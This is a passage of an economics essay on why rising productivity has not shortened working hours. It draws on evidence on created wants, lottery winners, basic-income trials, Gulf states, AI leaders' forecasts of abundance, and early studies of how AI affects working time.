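John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that firms in a rich country create the wants they then satisfy, mainly through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the "dependence effect". If he was right, people's continued striving does not show that they urgently need more, because they would not have missed the goods if nobody had promoted them. Galbraith also thought advertising shifted spending toward private goods. Because firms advertise cars but nobody advertises clean streets, the country ends up with, in the words Friedman quotes, "private opulence and public squalor".

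Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion did not follow. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want most things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had ever written one, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek added that each producer is only one influence among many, so no single firm can determine what people want.

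Hayek was right that a want can be important whatever its origin, and this weakens Galbraith's claim that more private goods are worth little. But he conceded most of Galbraith's explanation for why wants kept growing, agreeing that they come largely from the society around us and that producers help to shape them. Both men's accounts therefore count against the forecast that wants would run out.

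There is little evidence on advertising's overall effect. Television reached some American cities years before others in the 1950s, and in 2010 Matthew Baker and Lisa George used this difference to find that families with earlier access were more likely to borrow to buy household goods. But advertising has made up roughly 2 percent of American output for most of the past century, so it is unlikely to explain a change in working hours around 1970. It may do more to spread particular wants than to raise the total, and Friedman considers the question far from settled.

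### Different explanations for different people

In *Why Hasn't Economic Progress Lowered Work Hours More?* (2016), a lecture at Duke University, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why growth had not reduced the average number of hours Americans work. That average combines people in very different positions, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover all of them.

For American women after 1970, the rising pay lost by taking time off and new kinds of job seem to matter most. For men on middling wages, Friedman's explanation of stalled incomes comes first, along with the rising cost of taking part in ordinary life. The behaviour of both groups can be explained without assuming that they came to want money more. The highly paid could have worked less but chose to work more. They had the most pay to lose by taking time off, the largest rewards for getting ahead and the most interesting work, so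 we can't tell from their hours how much of their effort comes from wanting money or rank and how much from liking the job. Americans work longer hours than Germans in large part because of differences in holidays, unions and law.

So the constraints explain a large part of the missing leisure, perhaps most of it for people with middle incomes. The rest depends on wants. People with high incomes could have bought the 1930 living standard many times over, yet they still found more worth working for. The most convincing explanations are new goods and comparison with others, and advertising probably adds to both.

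### How much would be enough?

Economics textbooks often present unlimited wants as a fact about human nature. To test this, the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal" life and say how much money they would want in it (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, 2022). They framed the question as a choice of lottery so that people would not think about the effort or risk of getting rich. Every lottery offered the same chance of winning, and each prize was ten times the last, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would then have made the winner the richest person in the world.

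Someone with unlimited wants should choose the largest prize, $100 billion, but only 8 to 39 percent of people in each country did. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) reports that most people in India and Russia chose $1 million or less. Those who chose $100 billion tended to be younger and to live in cities. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, so greed was not always the motive, although they did not rank helping others higher among their values than other people did.

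The limits people gave are high. Invested at 4 percent after inflation, $10 million yields $400,000 a year, almost five times the income of the typical American household. If incomes grew by 2 percent a year, that household would need about eighty years to reach that income, so even a finite want can keep people working for a lifetime. The choices were also hypothetical, and people who reach the amount they chose may then want more. But people in richer countries did not systematically want more than people in poorer ones, which counts against the idea that everyone's ideal rises in step with their income.

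In American surveys from 1975 to 1991, interviewers showed people a list of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, and asked which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded from these surveys that people wanted about two more goods than they had, however much their incomes grew. Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that he and Bongiorno reanalysed the data using all the participants, where Easterlin had used selected groups. They found that richer people had fewer unmet wants, and that a substantial share had none.

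Journal reviewers who resisted the new analysis pointed out that a list of ten goods can't capture everything people might want, though the objection applies to Easterlin's version too. Bain and Bongiorno also looked at broader questions in the same surveys and found that only about half of Americans said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, and American students moved in the same direction. So at least a large minority of the population has limited wants at any one time, but those limits can change, and in the United States they rose while the country was getting richer.

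At a conference in 1966, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society", arguing that people can become affluent either by producing a lot or by wanting little. He relied on two sets of observations. Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur found that small Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, spent about four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. Richard Lee followed a camp of !Kung people in the Kalahari for four weeks in 1964 and found that adults gathered and hunted for about fifteen hours a week, the working week Keynes had predicted.

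Both sets of figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. The Australian groups had left mission settlements to live off the land for the study, and the researchers observed each for two weeks at most. Lee's fifteen hours covered only the search for food, and the total rose to about 42 hours a week when he later added making and mending tools, cooking and other housework. Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell showed in 1981 that women in another Australian group spent many hours grinding seeds, which also counts as work. In a 2000 review of the debate, the anthropologist David Kaplan added that the !Kung were often thin and hungry for part of the year.

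Foragers do seem to have more free time than farmers, though less than Sahlins thought. Mark Dyble and colleagues reported in 2019 that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who had taken up farming worked about thirty hours a week outside the camp, while those who mainly foraged worked about twenty. Sahlins also gave a practical reason for foragers' modest wants, largely unrelated to temperament. Nomads have to carry everything they own, so a second cooking pot is a burden, and people who must share what they have with the whole camp gain little by accumulating it.

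## What do people do when they no longer need to earn?

Most people who receive unearned money keep working, but somewhat less than before. The best evidence comes from lotteries. Chance decides who wins, so winners should resemble other players who bought the same tickets, and any later difference between them is due to the money. A prize also leaves hourly pay unchanged, so it affects work only by making people richer, which economists call the income effect.

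### Lottery winners

In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) compared two groups who played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. One was 237 winners of prizes paid over twenty years, and the other was 259 season-ticket holders who had won at most $5,000. The large prizes averaged about $55,000 a year, while the winners' own earnings had averaged less than $15,000. For every extra $100 of yearly prize money, winners earned about $11 less.

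The 43 biggest winners received an average of $160,000 a year. The share with any earnings fell from 70 percent just before the win to 33 percent six years later. Among the season-ticket holders it fell from 69 to 57 percent, probably because many were reaching retirement age. So more than half of the big winners who would otherwise have been earning still were. But the group is small, fewer than half of the winners returned the questionnaire, and those who had won the most were the least likely to reply.

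Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, avoided the problem of missing replies by using Swedish government records on about 200,000 lottery players aged 21 to 64. They compared only players who had the same chance of winning a given prize. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000), nearly six times the typical Swede's yearly disposable income in 2000, reduced the winner's earnings by about 5.5 percent and their working time by 1.3 hours a week, or about a quarter of an hour per working day. Winners cut back almost at once and were still earning less ten years later. They were no more likely to change employer or occupation.

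Americans seem to respond more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, found that households earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given year. The estimate comes from the tax records of 90,731 lottery winners, half of whom gained $44,000 or less per adult after tax.

Suppose a worker who earns $25 an hour starts to receive $10,000 a year for life. At the American rate, they would earn $5,000 less a year, which means working 200 fewer hours, or about four fewer hours in a forty-hour week. Cutting their week to Keynes's fifteen hours would take about $65,000 a year, more than the $52,000 they earn now. This assumes that the response stays the same as the sums grow, which nobody has tested on ordinary workers. But it suggests why a moderate rise in wealth would not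 produce a fifteen-hour week, since people use only about half of the money to work less and spend the rest.

The nationwide American and Massachusetts estimates differ partly because the Massachusetts prizes were so large. Someone who earns $40,000 and wins $400,000 a year can give up at most 10 cents of earnings for each dollar won, even by quitting work. Golosov and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where yearly earnings fell by more than $5.50 per $100 won for the smaller prizes but by less than $1 for prizes above $1 million. The difference from Sweden is harder to explain because it remained when they used comparable measures, which suggests that how people respond to a windfall depends on where they live.

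The richest quarter of the American winners reduced their yearly earnings by 3.1 dollars for every 100 dollars won, and the poorest quarter by 1.3 dollars. High earners lose more pay for each hour they take off, so their larger drop in earnings may represent less time. At 60 dollars an hour, 3.1 dollars is about three minutes of work, while at 15 dollars an hour, 1.3 dollars is about five. Poorer winners were also more than twice as likely to leave work entirely after a prize of the same size. High earners, who now work the longest hours, may therefore have been more attached to their jobs, though the records do not include hours worked.

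Few winners seem to have used the money to start businesses. Winners' income from self-employment fell in both Sweden and the United States, whereas several earlier studies had found that inheritances and other windfalls led people to start businesses.

### Heirs

In 1891 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie warned that large inheritances weaken children's talent and energy. The economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this in 1993 with American tax records from the 1980s. They found that single people who inherited more than $150,000 were about four times as likely to leave the workforce over the next few years as those who inherited less than $25,000. Yet more than four-fifths of the workers who received the larger inheritances kept working.

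Inheritance is a weaker test than a lottery win. Heirs often know the money is coming and may have worked less for years because of it, in which case the change in their work after the death understates the money's effect. Some heirs may also leave work because they are grieving or have an estate to settle.

### Monthly cash

Regular payments, like lottery prizes, can free people from earning. Between 1968 and 1980 the US government ran four trials of a negative income tax, which tops up poor families' incomes by an amount that shrinks as they earn more. The economist Philip Robins compared the results in 1985 and found that, on average, husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four.

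These figures probably overstate how much a plain gift would reduce work. If a family is guaranteed $10,000 a year and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, an extra hour of work at $20 brings in only $10. The payment therefore reduces work through a substitution effect as well as an income effect. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, note that many families dropped out of the trials and that some misreported their income.

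In 2017 and 2018 Finland's government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month, which they kept even if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group. They also said they were more satisfied with their lives, though only a minority answered the survey. A new law tightened the benefit conditions for other unemployed people in 2018, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra work was due to the payment. The payment also roughly equalled the benefit it replaced, so it hardly made anyone richer and provides little evidence about what people do when they no longer need to earn.

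Vivalt and colleagues studied a trial in which two charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

People receiving $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and their labour market participation rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their own income, not counting the payment, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The difference grew over the three years but seemed to narrow towards the end, when recipients were doing more to look for work.

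Participants used a phone app to record their activities on randomly chosen days. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and a little went to driving and managing their finances. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but they were not clearly more likely to start one. They did not move into better jobs.

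People in their twenties may have been an exception. CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, an article from a Washington think tank that supports income programmes, reports that this group worked just under two hours a week less and replaced most of that time with education. Vivalt and colleagues are more cautious, because the extra years of schooling in their data could have been due to chance.

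Researchers in Germany ran a similar trial and found no reduction in work. A charity gave 122 people who lived alone 1,200 euros a month for three years, until 2024. The German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 that they had kept working about forty hours a week, as had the comparison group. Recipients slept more, spent more time with friends, and reported being more satisfied with their lives. But 122 people are too few to rule out a drop of an hour or two a week, so the result does not clearly contradict the American one.

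From 2022 the Irish government paid 325 euros a week to 2,000 artists chosen at random from those who applied. They spent several more hours a week on their art than the applicants who were not chosen. This is the kind of response that Wilde hoped for, but the artists had a vocation before they had the money, so the trial does not show how many other people have one.

American cities, counties and charities ran at least 122 smaller pilots between 2017 and 2025, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Together these paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each. In the 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment, the share of recipients with a job was on average 0.8 percentage points higher than in the comparison groups. Only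 four of the 30 gave money to at least 500 people, and a small pilot can easily miss an effect of this size or show one by chance.

Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, concludes from over 40 pilots in its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of them. But some of its evidence lacks random comparison groups, and many of the pilots took place while employers were rehiring after the pandemic, when more people would have found full-time jobs anyway. The pilots are reasonable evidence that a few hundred dollars a month does not make many people quit their jobs, though few recipients could have afforded to.

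### What happened to people's goals?

Most of these studies measured earnings and hours, and provide much less evidence of what people wanted. The Swedish and American lottery researchers used government records, which contain nothing about ambition or interest in status. The Massachusetts survey covered savings, cars and houses. None of the three studies measured volunteering, so they cannot show whether winners spent their extra time on the public service Godwin expected.

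In the Texas and Illinois trial, recipients' political views hardly changed, and they were no more likely to take part in politics, the same researchers report in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*. The researchers also found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society, according to *New Research*, a list of papers by Miller, one of the trial's economists. Recipients worked a little less but, if anything, valued work more, which is nearly the opposite of the usual forecast.

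Valuing work is different from loving money, though, so this does not show whether the love of money persisted or faded. Recipients spent most of the payments, and after three years their savings minus their debts were about the same as the comparison group's. Parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. People with ordinary unmet needs would do the same, so we can learn little from this about the motives of people whose needs are met.

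The recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second they were no more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. Larger and more permanent sums may have a different effect. In 2020 Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the money had little effect on how happy they felt.

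Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, came closest to connecting motives with behaviour. They asked 117 winners how important work was in their lives and whether they had kept working. Most had kept working. Among people who had won large sums, those who considered work central were less likely to have quit. But the winners answered after deciding whether to quit, so those who had quit had a reason to play down how important work had been to them.

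### What retired people do

Retirement frees far more people from earning than lotteries do. It also frees their friends, and nobody expects a 70-year-old to have a job. According to the US government's time-use survey, Americans over 65 average about four hours of television a day and well under half an hour of volunteering. Kahn and Wiener expected most people with plenty of leisure to put great effort into music, languages or philosophy, but retired Americans mostly have not. Age and poor health explain some of this, and many retired people spend hours looking after grandchildren or a sick partner.

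Studies of retirement do not find that people generally break down when they stop working, as Keynes feared they might. How retirement affects them depends largely on whether they chose it. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found that Germans who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with their lives as before, because the benefit of more free time offset the loss of income. Those who were forced to retire became less satisfied.

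Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found in the same German survey that life satisfaction hardly changed when people retired from a job but rose considerably when they retired from unemployment. Retiring gives unemployed people no more free time and usually no more money, but it means they no longer break a social rule that people of their age should work.

If that interpretation is right, it matters for the forecasts, because some of the misery of unemployment comes from other people's expectations, which could change if nobody had to work. Similarly, a 40-year-old lottery winner may keep a job partly because most other 40-year-olds have one.

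### Would you still work?

Since the 1950s, researchers have asked people whether they would keep working if they had enough money to live comfortably without working. In 1955, about 80 percent of Americans said they would, according to *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery* (2011), a blog post on a study by three psychologists at Bowling Green State University. The figure fell to about 72 percent by 1980 and kept declining gradually until 1994.

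The longest regular series does not show a steady decline in people's willingness to work as they became richer. The General Social Survey's *richwork* question, asked from 1973 to 2024, is whether people would continue to work if they had enough money to live "as comfortably as you would like" for life. Among those who answered that they would either continue or stop, 69 percent would have continued in 1973, 65 percent in 1974, 77 percent in 1980 and 72 percent in 2018. In 2024 the share was 65 percent, the same as in 1974, though output per head had more than doubled.

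The share did drop sharply between 2018 and 2021, to 62 percent, and has recovered only a little. The pandemic may have changed how people felt about their jobs. The survey also moved partly online in those years, and people may be more willing to say online than to an interviewer that they would stop working. It will take several more surveys to tell whether this is a real change.

Gallup (2013) found that about two-thirds of American workers said they would keep working if they won $10 million, most of them in the same job. Another 31 percent said they would stop, down from 39 to 44 percent in Gallup's polls between 1997 and 2005. Gallup suggested that the recession after 2007 might have made people value their jobs more.

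The decline is clearer in Japan, where the share of people who said they would keep working even if they had enough money fell from 70 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2013 (Institute of Statistical Mathematics, *If had enough money, still work*). In surveys of seven countries between 1987 and 1993, also published by the institute, the share ranged from 39 percent in West Germany to 64 percent in Japan, with the United States at 58. If these answers are sincere, Americans may work longer than Germans partly because they are more attached to working, and not only because of differences in holidays, unions and law. But countries also differ in what people think they ought to say.

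These answers roughly match what big winners do, though the share of people who say they would keep working is larger than the share of winners who don't cut back at all. The question also doesn't cover hours, so someone who would work only two days a week could honestly answer "continue to work", as could anyone working the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted.

### One winner among people who still work

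All the lottery and cash studies are limited because they look at a few people freed from the need to earn in a society where everyone else still has to. They could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much people would cut back on work in a society of plenty.

Studies of lottery winners could underestimate how much less people would work if nobody needed to earn, because free time is worth more when other people have it too. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) found that unemployed Americans feel much better at weekends, with an improvement almost as large as workers', although every day is free for them. Weekends are when their friends and families are around. A lottery winner who stops working on Tuesdays would get more out of the day if the neighbours were also off.

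Studies of windfalls could overestimate how much universal abundance would reduce work, because a windfall also moves the recipient up relative to everyone else. *On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the cash trial in Texas and Illinois, notes that recipients improved their relative position as well as their absolute one. Extra money helps one family outbid others for positional goods, such as a flat near a good school, but gives no advantage if every family gets it.

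When some people receive a windfall, others seem to want more. The Dutch postcode lottery gives money to everyone with a ticket in the winning postcode, and a new BMW to one of them. Peter Kuhn, Peter Kooreman and colleagues found in 2011 that people who lived next door to winners but had won nothing were more likely to buy a car soon afterwards.

Most of the sums were also small or short-lived. A 30-year-old who expects to live another 50 years and receives $36,000 over three years gains only about $720 for each remaining year of life. Economic theory predicts that such a person would save most of the money and hardly change their working hours. Participants in the Texas and Illinois trial instead spent nearly all of it as it came, so their response may be closer to the effect of a lasting payment than the trial's short duration suggests. But they knew they would need a job when the payments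 ended, which was a reason not to give one up.

### When a whole population gets the money

Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The 2019 dividend was $1,606. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose job figures had moved like Alaska's before the dividend. They found that the share of Alaskans with a job had not changed, while the share working part-time had risen by 1.8 percentage points.

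Alaska's dividend may have led some people to work less while creating jobs for others, because Alaskans spent the money in local shops and restaurants. A lottery study cannot detect this effect, because a single winner's spending creates few jobs. A payment to everyone may therefore reduce employment less than the responses of individual recipients would suggest. But a family of four cannot live on $6,400 a year, so we can learn little from Alaska about what people would do if they no longer needed to earn.

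The small, oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf come closer. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free schooling and health care, help with housing and, for most who want one, a government job. About four in five employed citizens work for the state, and foreigners do most of the other work. Many citizens could live comfortably by 1930 standards with very little effort. Becker and Rayo's hearsay about three- or four-hour workdays concerns people like them.

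Gulf citizens do not seem to have stopped wanting more. In 2013 Kuwait's parliament passed a law to relieve citizens of interest on their consumer loans, after years of pressure from borrowers. Qatar's development strategy for 2011 to 2016 listed heavy borrowing by Qatari families as a concern. Families there also compete with expensive weddings and cars. This is evidence that people who share economic security can still have strong relative needs, as Bellamy expected, though there are few good surveys of how Gulf citizens' wants have changed.

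Governments have also changed how much their citizens work without making them richer or poorer. In Saudi Arabia, which is less wealthy per citizen than some of its Gulf neighbours, the share of women in the labour force rose from under a fifth in 2017 to around a third a few years later. In that time, the government let women drive, relaxed the rules on male guardians and pushed private employers to hire Saudis. Oil income had paid for much of the earlier arrangement, but it was because of law and custom that women were the ones who stayed at home.

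The Gulf is still an imperfect model of abundance. Its governments distribute oil money to citizens mostly through jobs, so nobody can tell how many would stay at home if they received the money anyway. The labour comes from foreigners rather than machines. In Qatar, foreigners outnumber citizens by roughly seven to one, and most earn far less. Citizens therefore get part of their status from being citizens, and they would lose that part if machines did the work and everyone had a share of the wealth.

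## What do people now predict AI will do to human goals, and what has been seen so far?

The heads of the leading AI companies expect machines to do for everyone roughly what oil does for the citizens of Kuwait and Qatar. They agree that output will grow enormously but differ more about what people will want afterwards. Most have addressed that question in only a few sentences, in essays and interviews about something else.

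### How much, how soon and for whom

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that output might grow by a sustained 10 to 20 percent a year. He repeats the figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). An economy growing at 10 percent a year becomes eight times as large in about 22 years, and at 20 percent it does so in less than twelve. Keynes allowed a century for an eightfold rise in living standards. Amodei writes only that such growth "may be possible", so this is closer to an estimate of what the economy could do than a forecast of what it will do.

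Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was less cautious in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), where he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *Wired* the same month that what he calls "radical abundance" could begin around 2030 if everything went well. That condition is so loose that it could explain almost any failure of the prediction.

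Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, bases his prediction more on robots. In a September 2026 interview with China Media Group, he predicted a billion humanoid robots by the next decade at the latest and "effectively universal high income". Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, notes that Musk has made similar predictions for years and keeps pushing the date back. Kanchwala, in *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, reports that Musk thinks money could become irrelevant by 2036, so this version can at least be checked.

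Some economists do not expect AI to bring abundance. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates that it will add only about 1 percent to output by 2035, according to Kanchwala's *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. But Acemoglu published that estimate in 2024 and assumed that firms could profitably hand over only a small share of tasks to AI within ten years. AI agents can now do far more than the chatbots of that time.

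Musk is the only one of the four who simply predicts that everyone will get a high income. He has used the phrase "universal high income" since a British summit on AI safety in 2023. Kanchwala notes that he did not explain there how it differed from a basic income. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that sharing the gains fairly was more of a political question. Altman proposed in 2021 that the United States tax large companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult.

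Amodei fears AI could create an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. In a June 2026 essay, he suggested that governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, and mentioned capital accounts for everyone as another option. Wilkins (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used*. Governments could ignore these proposals however productive the machines became.

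### Will work become a hobby?

At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would be optional within ten to twenty years. People would work the way they now play sports or grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. In the China Media Group interview, he imagined robots teaching, minding children and caring for elderly parents.

Yet a few days later Musk told reporters at the White House that jobs had always changed and would change again. He recalled the buildings full of people who once did calculations by hand, and said that nobody was pining to go back. Kanchwala reports that Musk expected roles to evolve and did not expect mass job loss. Perhaps Musk thinks new jobs will replace old ones only for a while, but a student choosing a career would still get opposite advice from the two statements.

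Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against new jobs replacing the old ones as they did when farming shrank, because he expects AI to be good at the new jobs too. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His chapter on the subject is titled "Player piano", after Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about a country where machines leave most people with nothing useful to do. In Amodei's account, working hours would first fall through unemployment, which Juanita Kreps warned the Senate in 1967 not to mistake for leisure.

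Altman expects people to stay busy. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. By doing so, it at least conceded Walter Reuther's point that somebody has to agree to a shorter week. Behavioral Scientist's *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?* similarly argues that employers do not simply let workers choose their hours.

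### Will people want different things?

Musk's claim about money is more about supply than motives. He imagines robots producing more than people could consume, and if nothing were scarce, prices would be unnecessary whatever people were like. He seems to expect that people will still want castles, since he told China Media Group that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle". Pavithran reports in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* that by late October Musk was calling saving pointless. Bellamy's Dr Leete said much the same of Boston in 2000.

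The forecast depends on output exceeding what people want. Bain and Bongiorno's evidence that most people's wants have limits gives it some support, but only if people want things robots can make. Robots might build everyone a castle, but a hill above a particular beach would have room for only a few.

Musk himself is a poor example of his forecast. Fore reports that his wealth grew by some $300 billion in 2026 up to late September, and that Tesla has granted him a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, with a million humanoid robots among its targets. Musk told investors in October 2025 that he wanted the shares to have enough influence over the company that would build a "robot army", not to spend. If so, his motive is power, which Dr Leete expected to outlast any need for money.

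Altman's prediction is nearly the opposite of Keynes's. He writes that people will find "new things to do and new things to want", and that their expectations will rise along with what they can make. The past century supports this forecast better than any other made by the head of an AI company. But in this forecast, abundance does not change people's goals. Altman thinks the 2030s may not be very different in the ways that matter most, and that people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

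In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and it does not seem to bother them much. He spends plenty of time swimming, playing video games and talking to friends, none of which has economic value. He expects people to keep spending years on difficult projects. In his 2026 essay, he adds that society will have to stop tying people's worth to the economic value they produce. Here he moves from forecast to advice, as Edward Kennedy did in 1967.

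Wilkins, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* profile, also reports that before Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, he argued that immersive video games could be the political answer to the unrest that would follow when AI took people's jobs. It is unclear whether he still thinks so. Playing such games is closer to how retired Americans spend their evenings than to the sport, chess and philosophy that Kahn and Wiener expected.

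The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses these questions throughout his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). He responds to Keynes directly, whereas Altman and Amodei argue mainly from the history of farm work. Bostrom accepts that Keynes was right about economic growth and wrong about working hours. He suggests that rich people might keep working to buy new goods, to compete with one another, or to pay for social projects large enough to absorb any amount of money.

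But Bostrom then asks what would happen if machines did every job better and more cheaply than any human. People might want more as much as ever, but working longer would no longer get it for them. If he is right, the failure of the fifteen-hour week to arrive is little evidence of whether people would work in such a world, because those who kept working after 1930 earned something by it.

If technology reached its limits, Bostrom thinks, losing one's job would be the lesser problem, which he calls "shallow redundancy". Someone might plan to fill the free time with exercise, study and raising children. But a drug could keep the body fit, a device could put knowledge straight into the brain, and a robot might be better at much of the parenting. He calls this "deep redundancy". People would still have pleasure, experiences and activities worth having for themselves, and goals they adopt on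 purpose, as players do in a game. Because this projection is conditional, it can't be tested against a date.

### What would stay scarce

Several writers who take advanced AI seriously expect people to keep competing because some things, most obviously land, would remain scarce. Altman's 2021 plan proposed taxing land partly for that reason. The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs wrote in 2022 that people may also want a human priest or judge even if a machine could do the job as well.

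Amodei doubts that people's preference for the human touch will preserve enough work for nearly everyone. He notes that many people find it easier to talk to an AI about their problems than to a therapist, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. Altman, by contrast, thinks people are "hard-wired" to care about what other people think and do, and that they do not care much about machines.

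If Altman is right, human attention cannot become abundant. Every hour of attention one person receives is an hour somebody else gives, so people cannot, on average, receive more than they give. Machines could free people to spend more hours on one another, but anyone who wanted a larger audience than most would have to draw it away from others.

In chess, a small test of these predictions, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and phones now play better than any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest site for online play, passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, and spectators still follow human champions. This supports Amodei, since better machines have not spoiled the game for people. It also supports those who expect striving to continue, because the players compete for rank.

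Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that if machines can fully replace workers, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will grow very large unless governments tax capital heavily. In that case, even if the money motive fades in most people, as some forecast, the few who still have it could come to own most of the wealth. Suppose ten people start with equal wealth that earns 10 percent a year. Nine decide they have enough and spend their returns, while the tenth reinvests everything. After thirty years the tenth owns about two-thirds of the total.

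### Working time since ChatGPT

So far there is little sign that AI has given people much more free time, and it may have taken some away. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Those in more exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure, especially leisure away from screens, both as AI gradually developed and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

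Someone who moves into a job highly exposed to AI works an estimated 3.5 hours longer per week, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025), from Emory Business, at the university where Jiang teaches. That is a bigger change than monthly cash produced in the Texas and Illinois trial, and in the opposite direction.

Jiang and colleagues propose three causes of the longer hours. AI makes an hour of work more productive, so an extra hour is worth more. It also helps employers monitor staff. And workers in exposed jobs seem to have worse alternatives, so they will put up with more. The effect on hours was stronger where workers had little bargaining power and the gains went to firms or customers. If higher productivity raised pay, it could lengthen hours through the ordinary substitution effect, but monitoring and weak bargaining power could lengthen them without giving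 workers anything they wanted in return. All three causes could operate even if people cared no more about money than before.

The diaries stop barely a year after ChatGPT appeared, and jobs exposed to AI differ from others in many ways. Studies of people who used the tools have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations with official records. They found that chatbots had not changed average hours or earnings, and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, and most spent it on other work.

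In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI tool built into email and documents to a random subset of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. The random assignment makes this the best evidence that AI can free a little time, but the tool was an assistant for office chores, and today's agents do much longer tasks.

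The newest evidence comes from *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), a study of an American technology firm with about 200 employees. Ye observed the firm for eight months in 2025 and held more than 40 interviews. The firm paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that other people used to do, and sent prompts at lunch or in the evening when an idea came to them. Some kept several AI agents running during meetings.

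In the moment, people described momentum and a sense of being able to do more. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the University of California, that some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back over their work as a whole. She also described a cycle in which extra output raises expectations until the extra effort becomes standard. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work and called the gain in productivity exhausting.

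Ye studied a single firm and had no comparison group, so she cannot say how many hours AI added. But her interviews, unlike diaries, show why employees did more. AI made doing more feel possible and often enjoyable, which looks like work for its own sake. Once their colleagues were also doing more, the situation became closer to Ann and Ben's race for the house by the sea, in which either would fall behind by slowing down alone.

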